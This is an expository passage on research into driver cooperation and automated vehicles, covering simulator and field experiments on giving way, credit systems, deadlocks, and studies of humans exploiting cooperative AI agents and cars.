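In the karma model, each vehicle's balance and urgency stay hidden from its opponents. But somebody has to verify that a vehicle owns the points it bids. If points pass directly from one vehicle to the other, the two could in principle verify this themselves, while a common pool needs some central bookkeeping. If the records include the place and time of each encounter, they also reveal where people drive.

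Complete anonymity would undermine a credit system, because a driver who could open new accounts at will could spend the initial points, abandon the account and start again. Reputations have the same weakness, since a free rider with a bad reputation could return under a new identity. Points and reputations therefore have to be tied to something difficult to replace, such as the vehicle's registration, without revealing the vehicle's identity to every car nearby.

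Giving newcomers no points would remove the reward for starting again, but honest newcomers would be unable to outbid anyone at first. How long this lasts depends on the payment rule. With a common pool that pays 3 points per encounter, as in the three-car example, a newcomer who bids nothing has 9 points after three encounters. With direct payment, the newcomer has to earn points by giving way to drivers who bid for priority.

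A pool that distributes points to every registered vehicle also gives them to cars that stay parked. A household with a second car in the garage would collect points for it without that car ever giving way, and if it could use them for the first car, it would have twice as many points to use as a neighbour with one car. Giving points only to vehicles that have recently taken part in an encounter would prevent this.

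## Drivers who are asked to give way

Credits and reputations give drivers a reason to make room for others, but some drivers do it without either. In *Carrot and stick*, Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues (2018) tested how often people accept a small loss for a stranger's benefit, and whether status or points make them accept more often. The stakes closely match those of plan A in the running example. The driver who makes room loses one second, and the other gains 11 to 17 seconds.

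In the driving-simulator experiment, a car in the right lane of a motorway is catching up at about 120 km/h with a truck doing about 80. Faster cars fill the left lane. Unless one of them makes room, the right-lane car has to brake behind the truck, wait for several cars to pass, and speed up again. Its assistance system sends a request to a driver in the left lane. The cars drive themselves, so the driver only has to press a paddle on the steering wheel within about six seconds to accept or refuse. Gains and losses are measured relative to refusing.

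The 39 participants, 31 of them men, drove in each lane for half of their encounters, and simulated cars played the other role. A display showed participants whether they were behind schedule. They could catch up only by getting others to let them change lane, since speeding set off a buzzer and saved no time. Those who arrived on time had a chance of winning a €50 voucher.

### Why a driver might refuse

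Zimmermann and colleagues describe the encounter as a game with two moves. The left-lane driver accepts or refuses, and the right-lane driver then changes lane or stays behind the truck. Each driver's utility is

$$u = \psi s + \tau t - \rho r$$

Here *s* is how cooperative the outcome feels, *t* is the number of seconds gained or lost, and *r* is 1 for a lane change without a gap and 0 otherwise. The weights ψ, τ and ρ represent how much the driver cares about cooperation, time and risk. Risk far outweighs time in the model, so the right-lane driver never changes lanes without a gap.

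That leaves the left-lane driver with two possible outcomes. Making room has an *s* of 1 and takes a second, which gives a utility of ψ − τ. Refusing has an *s* of −1 and takes no time, which gives −ψ. The driver therefore accepts if

$$\tau < 2\psi$$

A relaxed driver agrees to give way, but a driver who is in enough of a hurry refuses. The values 1 and −1 come from ratings in an earlier experiment and only rank the outcomes, so the exact factor of 2 means little.

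Zimmermann and colleagues call the hurried driver's refusal to give way individually rational. As with free riding, everyone does worse if everyone refuses, because the same drivers are later stuck behind a truck and need others to give way to them.

The condition does not include the other driver's gain, so the model predicts the same answer whether the request would save that driver 2 seconds or 17 seconds. The gain does matter in a planner with a cooperation factor λ. There, the left-lane car makes room for a gain of 11 seconds if λ is above 1/11, and for a gain of 17 seconds if λ is above 1/17. These thresholds are so low and so close together that the experiment could hardly show which of the two models describes people better.

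### Two-thirds accepted without a reward

Participants drove under four conditions:

| Condition | What it added | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 67% |
| Requester's status | A colour showed how often the requester had recently made room | 61% |
| Both statuses | Participants had a colour too, and other drivers responded to it | 86% |
| Points | The requester paid for the gap | 87% |

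In the baseline, participants accepted two-thirds of the requests even though accepting delayed them and earned them nothing. Acceptance rates varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that many people will accept rational cooperation when their own loss is tiny and the other driver's gain is large.

The experiment doesn't show that participants would want their car to maximise total utility. A driver with a cooperation factor of 0.1 would accept all of these requests, but in the merge would choose plan C, which saves both cars three seconds, over plan A. The loss was also always one second, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would give up four seconds to save someone else five. The requesters were simulated, so no real person benefited from the participants' help.

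### Time pressure and other drivers' refusals

*Acting together by mutual control* (Zimmermann, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment with the same assistance system but no time pressure. Of the 25 participants, 36 per cent made room without the system, compared with 88 per cent with it. Since they had been told to be cooperative in both cases, the difference suggests that many drivers who fail to make room are willing to help but don't notice the need in time or don't know what to do.

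Zimmermann and colleagues give time pressure as the main reason for the fall from 88 per cent in that experiment to 67 per cent in the later one. They acknowledge that the two experiments are hard to compare. The earlier participants answered one request instead of six, and they were told to be cooperative, which may itself have raised the figure.

The simulated drivers also behaved differently between the experiments. In the baseline of the later experiment, they granted a third, half or two-thirds of a participant's requests, depending on the group. Participants in these groups accepted 56, 58 and 83 per cent of the requests they received, respectively. So those who met the most helpful drivers made room almost as often under time pressure as people had without it. Each group had only 12 to 14 members, but much of the fall in acceptance may be a response to other drivers' refusals.

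Participants also accepted requests more often once they were on schedule. In the baseline, they accepted 63 per cent when late and 77 per cent when on time. This comparison has the same problem, since other drivers' refusals could have made a participant late. The points condition is a better test because the simulated drivers there always agreed. Participants still accepted only 79 per cent of requests when late, compared with 96 per cent when on time. Being in a hurry therefore probably makes people less willing to give way, although lateness wasn't randomly assigned and some of the difference could reflect how far into the drive participants were.

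### How well status and points worked

A driver's colour was green if their last two answers were acceptances, red if both were refusals and yellow if there was one of each. When participants could see only the requester's colour, they accepted 86 per cent of requests from green drivers, 58 per cent from yellow ones and 36 per cent from red ones. The overall acceptance rate did not rise, because participants helped some drivers more and others less.

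Refusing a red driver saves one second but makes that driver lose at least 11, so each refusal lowers total utility by at least ten seconds compared with making room. Refusing may still be useful if it discourages free riding. However, like any mark of bad standing, a colour doesn't show why a driver refused.

Participants took an average of 3.2 seconds to answer red drivers and 2.6 seconds to answer green ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that accepting is the spontaneous response and that people need time to decide to punish someone, though the experiment did not measure what caused the delay.

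When participants had a colour of their own, they accepted 86 per cent of requests: 97 per cent of those from green drivers and 76 per cent of those from red ones. Participants who were green at the time made 28 of the 32 refusals, and 25 of those 28 were to yellow or red drivers. Most participants punished others only when their own status was high enough to withstand some loss.

A green colour could save participants a lot of time in this experiment, so the results don't show that recognition alone works about as well as compensation. The simulated drivers always made room for green participants, did so half the time for yellow ones, and never did for red ones. A green driver who refused a request saved one second but became yellow. If that driver then needed a gap before regaining green status, the expected loss was half of 11 to 17 seconds, or 5.5 to 8.5 seconds. Even a completely selfish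 participant therefore had good reason to accept. No condition gave participants a colour that other drivers ignored, which would have tested the effect of recognition alone.

In the points condition, the requester gave up 4 to 12 points. The driver who made room received 3 to 9 of them, and the drivers behind received the rest. This partly solves the problem of followers being delayed by a manoeuvre they had no say in. The points had no cash value, but participants were told to aim for a high score. They started with 100 points, finished with between 83 and 114, and never ran out. They might have bargained differently if they had started with fewer points.

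The simulated drivers were also more helpful under both systems. With points, they granted every request, and with both statuses visible, they granted every request from a green participant. The baseline group that met the most helpful drivers reached 83 per cent without either system, so some of the increase to 86 and 87 per cent may be a response to better treatment rather than to the incentives. A condition in which everyone made room without colours or points would have helped to separate the two effects.

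Points also discouraged people from asking. In the other conditions the car sent requests automatically, but here participants decided for themselves, and they asked in only 64 per cent of cases. If all drivers asked and accepted as often as these participants did, about 56 per cent of encounters would end in cooperation, compared with 67 per cent in the baseline. Participants asked in 90 per cent of cases when they were late but in only 18 per cent when they were on time. Like karma, the points directed more of the help to drivers in a hurry, but they probably reduced the total time saved.

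Participants rated status more favourably than points. They rated the condition with both statuses above the baseline on eight of nine questions, including whether others appreciated their cooperation. The points condition scored about the same as the baseline, except that participants felt more able to make others cooperate. In interviews, some questioned having to pay or face penalties for a lane change in an automated car. None of the nine questions asked whether losing a second was fair.

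All participants spent half of their encounters in each lane, so the results may not hold for drivers with fixed roles. Each drive also lasted only about half an hour, and Zimmermann and colleagues ask whether the incentives would keep working over a longer period.

### What drivers do on real roads

Mujcic and Leibbrandt, in *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, observed 316 drivers who did not know they were part of an experiment. An experimenter waited in a car in a side lane of a busy shopping-centre car park in Brisbane, Australia, and a hidden camera recorded whether approaching drivers stopped to let the car out. In one version of the experiment 15 per cent stopped, compared with 32 per cent in the other version, where a second experimenter had just let the approaching driver out of another side lane.

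This supports the simulator finding that people who receive help are more likely to help a third person. Drivers who had passed at least three lanes since receiving the favour still stopped more than 30 per cent of the time, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to drivers moving slowly after pulling out and finding it easier to stop. Mujcic and Leibbrandt consider gratitude a likely explanation, though they can't rule out that seeing someone stop reminds drivers of a norm. They observed the next encounter within about 100 metres, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next junction.

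Traffic made an even larger difference than the favour:

| | Clear road | Slow traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driver had received no favour | 4% stopped | 56% stopped |
| Another driver had just made room for them | 20% stopped | 81% stopped |

Drivers probably give way when it takes little time or effort. A driver who stops in slow traffic loses hardly any time, while one on a clear road has to brake and pull away again.

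However, the other driver's gain also depends on traffic. On a clear road, the waiting car can pull out as soon as the passing car has gone. Stopping may then delay the passing driver more than it helps the waiting driver, and a planner that maximised total utility wouldn't stop either. In slow traffic, the waiting driver may face a long queue if nobody gives way. The 4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of selfishness, because these results don't show whether drivers considered only their own loss or also the other driver's gain.

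An earlier study in the same city, the University of Queensland's *After you or out of my way?* (2011), found drivers more courteous. About 40 per cent of roughly 1,000 commuters stopped to let someone in from a side road, which delayed them by a couple of seconds. Both sexes were about twice as likely to stop for the opposite sex as for their own. About half of older drivers stopped, but no more than a third of young ones did. Drivers of cheap cars were less willing to stop for expensive cars than for other cheap ones.

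Even if drivers ask and give way equally often, these differences will leave some with less help, and so more of the losses, because of their sex or their car. Neither has anything to do with how much time they stand to lose or how often they have helped others. A planner that gives every vehicle the same weight would avoid this particular unfairness.

The 2011 study also found that 60 per cent of drivers with a passenger stopped, compared with 33 per cent of those alone. In the car park, however, having a passenger made no difference. Drivers may behave better when someone is watching, but only in some places, or people travelling together on the commuter roads may have been in less of a hurry.

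Evidence from motorway merges is less encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues cite observations in which half of the lane changes at the end of a slip road were forced. This shows that cars often merge without anyone making room for them, but the figure doesn't show how many main-lane drivers noticed the merging car and chose not to help.

### How the request affects the answer

A driver who has to work out what another driver wants has less time to help. In *Investigation of Cooperative Driving Behaviour during Lane Change*, Heesen, Baumann and colleagues (2012) put several drivers into a shared simulation and found that their willingness to cooperate depended on whether they could anticipate what the others would do. In *Situational influencing factors on understanding cooperative actions in automated driving*, Stoll, Lanzer and Baumann (2020) found that willingness to cooperate was influenced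 by how much room a driver had to act, how critical the situation was, and how the other vehicle signalled its intention. The effect of the signal also depended on how critical the situation was, so the best way to ask may differ between an ordinary lane change and one at the end of a lane.

Jokhio, Dürr and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surrounding traffic on lane change dynamics*, summarise earlier work in which drivers preferred an early indication that another car wanted to change lane, and usually responded by braking. Bischoff and colleagues found in their simulated junction that earlier notice also reduced the loss to the driver who gives way. A planner that sends requests early may therefore get more help from other drivers and reduce their loss.

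Jokhio and colleagues studied the same encounter from the requester's side. They showed 29 people videos from a car that was indicating left as it approached a slower vehicle. A car behind in the left lane braked, kept its speed or accelerated. Participants saw braking as the most cooperative response and decided more quickly to change lanes when the other car braked.

Drivers are unlikely to feel grateful for a favour they didn't notice, which may matter for reciprocity. A car that opens a gap by easing off the accelerator early loses less time than one that brakes late, but its help may be harder to recognise. A dashboard message could make the favour visible without the extra braking.

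### Deadlocks, where nobody has priority

In all these cases, the driver who makes room has priority or is at least already in the lane. Traffic rules don't always determine who goes first, though. On a street narrowed by parked cars on both sides, for example, German law leaves it to the drivers to agree. The natural reference point is then that both drivers hesitate, and either order can be better for both than that.

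Imbsweiler (2019), in *Kooperation im Straßenverkehr in innerstädtischen Pattsituationen*, a German doctoral thesis on inner-city deadlocks, found that drivers perceived simple deadlocks as more cooperative when they went first, but complex ones as more cooperative when the other driver did. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, report a similar pattern for safety. Drivers felt safest going first at a narrow passage but going second at a T-junction, where three cars met.

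A planner that measures utility only in seconds would count going first as a gain in both places. At the T-junction, it could send a driver first who would rather wait, and record the other driver's wait as a sacrifice. Some drivers may find it worth waiting an extra second or two to see what everyone else does.

Giving way also fails if the other driver doesn't go. In a test-track experiment by Strelau and colleagues, 22 drivers, 21 of them men, repeatedly met an instructed driver at a narrow passage. When the instructed driver stopped, or braked and flashed the headlights, participants went first in 75 to 83 per cent of cases. When the instructed driver kept their speed, accelerated, or slowed down but kept coming, participants went first in 9 to 35 per cent. If participants thought the other driver was unwilling to cooperate, they were less likely to go even when that driver yielded.

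The helper's loss is certain in such cases, but the benefit depends on how the other driver responds. Suppose that yielding delays the helper by four seconds and saves the other driver five if they go, but nothing if they wait. The expected total rises only if they go more than 80 per cent of the time, which is close to the rates on the test track. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 11, they need to go only more than 9 per cent of the time. A clear signal is therefore much more important for plans with a small margin between gain and loss than for plan A.

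Participants felt most certain about going when the other driver braked and flashed the headlights. Imbsweiler found that drivers have explicit signals for yielding but claim the right to go first only through their driving. Strelau and colleagues recorded 40 encounters at a narrow passage on a street in Karlsruhe. Drivers who arrived second but went first mostly kept their speed or accelerated, while those who arrived first but went second mostly braked or stopped. Some of those who braked may have wanted to help, but others may just have been avoiding a car that wasn't going to stop.

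## How passengers and other drivers respond to a car that yields

A human driver chooses to make room, but when a planner does so, the car's passengers lose time because of a cooperation factor that somebody set earlier. Other drivers may also treat the car differently from a person who yields.

### Choosing in advance

In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments on whether people choose differently when they program a car than when they drive it. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans recruited online played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Whenever their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. They chose simultaneously, without communicating, ten times. Half decided at each stop, and the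 other half programmed the decision in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves.

The five experiments had 1,225 participants. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the second experiment suggested people who program a car cooperate more because they pay less attention to short-term rewards. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the experiment, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch explains that he had expected the opposite because earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested that AI representatives might make people more selfish.

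*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* again found that people who programmed a car in advance cooperated more. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when people let an artificial agent play for them in a game about a shared risk, though the effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents.

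This is fairly good evidence that people choose less selfishly when they decide in advance, but leaving the air conditioning off differs from giving way. Plan A in the merge is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the passengers of the car that brakes get nothing back in that encounter. An owner whose car keeps giving way might also change the setting. In de Melo's fourth experiment, participants adjusted their programs in response to the other players' behavior.

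An owner's cooperation factor affects only what their own car does for others. A selfish owner choosing it in advance would therefore set it to zero, even without knowing whether they will be on the main lane or the slip road. That uncertainty gives a selfish owner a reason to favour cooperation only if the same setting applies to everyone's car.

De Melo and his colleagues acknowledge that governments and manufacturers may share these decisions with owners. Manufacturers would have some influence even if owners had the final say, because participants in *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* made more cooperative final choices when the default setting was more cooperative. There is also some evidence for giving all vehicles the same setting. In the traffic simulations in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* (2023), two of the tested strategies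 worked better when all vehicles were equally courteous than when courtesy varied between vehicles but had the same average.

### Giving up time and giving up lives

In the best-known research on whether people would buy a self-sacrificing car, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked participants about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one of their six studies, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought this was the more moral choice. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars, but themselves preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

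Buyers might similarly want everyone else's car to give way and their own to go first, but the result is weak evidence of this because the stakes are so different. A passenger who loses a second is still alive to benefit from the next encounter. The total loss of time is also small. Someone who drives for an hour a day, has one such encounter per hour and gives way in half of them would lose about three minutes a year at one second each time, or twelve minutes at four seconds. The car may even save its owner time overall. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* found that courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic.

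Three minutes a year seems unlikely to put off many buyers. They may care more about how the ride feels, since passengers notice when their car brakes to let another in, but not the time they save when other cars yield to them. No one seems to have published a study asking people whether they would buy or ride in a car that gives up time for others, or whether an explanation or a promise that other cars would do the same would change their answer.

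The closest evidence comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants sat in simulated self-driving cars and accepted two-thirds of the requests to make room for another driver. However, they could refuse each request. Some people may be happy to do a favour but resent a car that does it without asking. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with cars that yield automatically, and telling some participants how much time the other driver had saved.

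### When the car prevents the collision

Automation can also change how drivers treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people steer small robot cars over the internet. Each pair of players played ten rounds in which they drove towards each other on a single-lane road, and at least one had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent, and players earned up to $1.50 per round depending on how quickly they arrived.

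Suppose a player gains *b* from a clear run and loses *c* by leaving the road. Over two rounds, each player gets 2*b* − *c* if they take turns giving way, but only 2*b* − 2*c* if both leave the road every time. Taking turns is therefore better for both, but they have to establish the pattern without discussing it.

Some cars braked automatically in front of an obstacle, some swerved automatically at the last moment, and some did both. Half of the pairs could also send each other the fixed messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

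| Assistance | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic swerving | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, exactly one player gave way in 35 per cent of rounds. Automatic braking raised this share to 49 per cent, and automatic swerving lowered it to 5 per cent. Automatic braking gave players more time but left the decision to them. With automatic swerving, two players who both drove straight on no longer crashed and lost no more time than if they had swerved themselves, so driving straight on was at least as good as giving way, whatever the other player did.

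The lack of reciprocity persisted after the researchers switched the swerving system off, which suggests that the players had failed to form a habit of reciprocating, in addition to responding to the payoffs. Each condition had only 15 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between the two systems is large. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, found that a more realistic setting encouraged reciprocity but that AI assistance still led to self-centred driving.

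If people stop taking turns once their cars prevent collisions, the software has to take turns for them. Mertens and colleagues warn that cooperation has only ever come from the human driver, so removing the driver removes it too.

### Experiments on exploiting cooperative machines

Human drivers may also be less considerate towards an automated car than towards each other. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played economic games for money against either another person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people did in the same game.

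In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with none. Each point was worth two cents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken games, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too.

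| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a human only where they could gain by exploiting it. Distrust doesn't explain the difference, because they expected roughly the same cooperation from both. In Stag Hunt, a player could outscore a cooperative machine only by giving up some of their own points, and the difference was not significant, so participants apparently cared more about their own gain than about beating a machine.

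In another game, the second player could take a risk to do the first player a favour, with no prospect of extra profit. When a human did this, 43 per cent of first players returned the favour, compared with 22 per cent when an AI did it. Those who exploited the AI also felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues described the AI differently and told some participants that it earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but less clearly in Chicken, the game that most resembles two cars heading for the same gap.

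The case for cooperating with a machine depends on whether anyone benefits from its points. In the Trust game, a second player who cooperates gives up 30 points so that the other gets 70, which raises the total by 40. But if nobody benefits from the AI's 70 points, cooperating only loses 30 points, and even someone who wants to maximise total utility should refuse. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that they differed drastically in how they handled the machine's payoff and what they told participants about it. An automated car often carries passengers who lose time when it is delayed, and an empty taxi may have a customer waiting. Drivers who think of these people may cooperate more than the players did. Karpus and colleagues call for research on machines whose payoffs matter to another person.

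The temptation was also much greater than in plan A. The second player in the Trust game needs a cooperation factor above 0.43 (30 divided by 70) to cooperate, compared with 0.09 for plan A.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, 66 per cent of second players in Japan returned a human's cooperation and 56 per cent returned an AI's, compared with 75 and 34 per cent in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people in Japan cooperated about equally often with both, at 41 and 42 per cent. People who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

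People in Japan seem to exploit machines less than Americans do, so drivers in one country may behave differently around a planner that works well in another. The paper's data don't support its stronger conclusion that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The ten-point difference in the Trust game could be chance, or a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

### Evidence from the road

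In a field experiment by Soni and others, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car, according to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026). The researchers attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reports that the experiment had only 18 participants and warns that such results may not carry over to everyday traffic. It also mentions another field experiment in which drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated.

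*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites researchers who dispute that exploitation explains how drivers respond to automated cars. They argue that drivers respond according to how much they trust the technology, not how the car drives. The paper also reports that aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit automated cars, so a few people could account for much of the problem.

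Recordings of ordinary traffic show people following automated cars at shorter distances than they follow human drivers. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because following closely doesn't delay the car in front, and drivers may do it because they find the car predictable. Research summaries disagree about whether people drive more or less smoothly behind automated cars. Entering a smaller gap in front of an automated car is more relevant, since that can force it to brake.

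### Does yielding invite exploitation?

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* summarises a game-theoretic analysis in which Millard-Ball argued that if a car always yields, everyone else's best strategy is to take the gap. Other drivers would learn to do this routinely, and the automated car would always lose out. The experiments support the claim that many people are willing to exploit a cooperative machine. No long-term study seems to have shown that drivers learn to exploit such cars increasingly over time, or that cooperation on real roads becomes one-sided as a result.

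The argument also runs together a car that is considerate and a car that avoids collisions. In the merge, pushing in saves a driver 10 seconds compared with waiting, if the main-lane car brakes in time. Suppose a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. If *q* is the probability that the main-lane car brakes in time, the expected gain from pushing in is

$$10q - 10{,}000(1-q)$$

which is positive when *q* is above about 0.999. Against a human who brakes in time in 99 per cent of cases, the driver loses 90 seconds on average. Against a car that does so in 99.99 per cent of cases, the driver gains 9 seconds.

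The cooperation factor doesn't appear in this calculation, because even a completely selfish car brakes to avoid a crash. People can push in front of it too, and they have more reason to. If the main-lane car makes room on request, as in plan A, asking delays the merging driver by 1 second and pushing in delays them by 2, so it is better to ask. If the car never makes room voluntarily, asking delays them by 12 seconds and pushing in still delays them by only 2. The main-lane car also does better by helping, because it loses 1 second instead of 5.

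The objection is more convincing against a car that yields to everyone, whatever the loss. A driver who wants to skip a queue might gain 2 seconds and delay the automated car by 5 seconds. A planner that maximises total utility would not let that driver in, but one that always yields would.

People can also exploit a cooperative car by never making room for it. Ophelia Deroy, a co-author of both Karpus papers, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars will cause traffic jams on side roads if nobody lets them in. The Trust game gives a rough, speculative idea of the effect. Suppose an automated car is on the main lane in half of its encounters and always makes room. In the other half, human drivers make room for it as often as second players returned cooperation:

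| | Others help in 75% of cases | Others help in 34% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1, gain 11 | +3.6 s | +1.4 s |
| Loss 4, gain 5 | −0.1 s | −1.2 s |

These are average gains per encounter compared with nobody making room. If human drivers help the automated car less than half as often as they help each other, it still gains with the stakes of plan A, but it clearly loses when the loss and gain are close in size.

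### Possible remedies

Manufacturers could make their cars more assertive without necessarily making them less cooperative, because a car that hesitates when it has the right of way can delay everyone. In Plan C, for example, the main-lane car speeds up and both cars save time. The choice matters more as driverless services grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's expansion to 15 American cities. But companies publish little about how their cars weigh other people's time, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a car that goes first more often gives other people less weight or just predicts better when they will stop.

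A car could also cooperate only with drivers who cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) found that AI agents based on language models could win as much cooperation from people as humans do if they acted fairly, but not if they acted selfishly or altruistically. This suggests always giving in is a poor way to earn cooperation, although driving offers far less opportunity for conversation. To apply this approach across encounters, a car would have to recognise drivers who had refused to help before, which raises the same privacy problems as credits and reputations. It could more easily respond to behaviour within a single encounter, by opening a gap for a driver who signals and waits but not for one who starts to push in. It would still have to brake if the driver pushing in carried on.

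Making automated cars recognisable could backfire if drivers behave differently only when they know that a car is automated. Karpus and colleagues consider letting machines pass as humans instead, but warn that people might then start to exploit other humans too, because they could never be sure who was a machine. It may be better for a car to signal that it is yielding than that it is automated. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, two short messages greatly increased turn-taking among players who controlled their own steering, but nobody has shown that a "Go ahead" from software has the same effect.

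The law could also discourage exploitation. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (2022) describes people as weighing what they gain by taking advantage of an automated car against the consequences of breaking a social rule. Fines would make those consequences more serious, and a car's cameras could provide evidence. German traffic law already requires "constant care and mutual respect" from all road users, but Mertens and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had translated this into a precise rule for automated vehicles. The requirement is also much easier to enforce against a driver who forces a car to brake than against one who has the right of way and never lets an automated car in.
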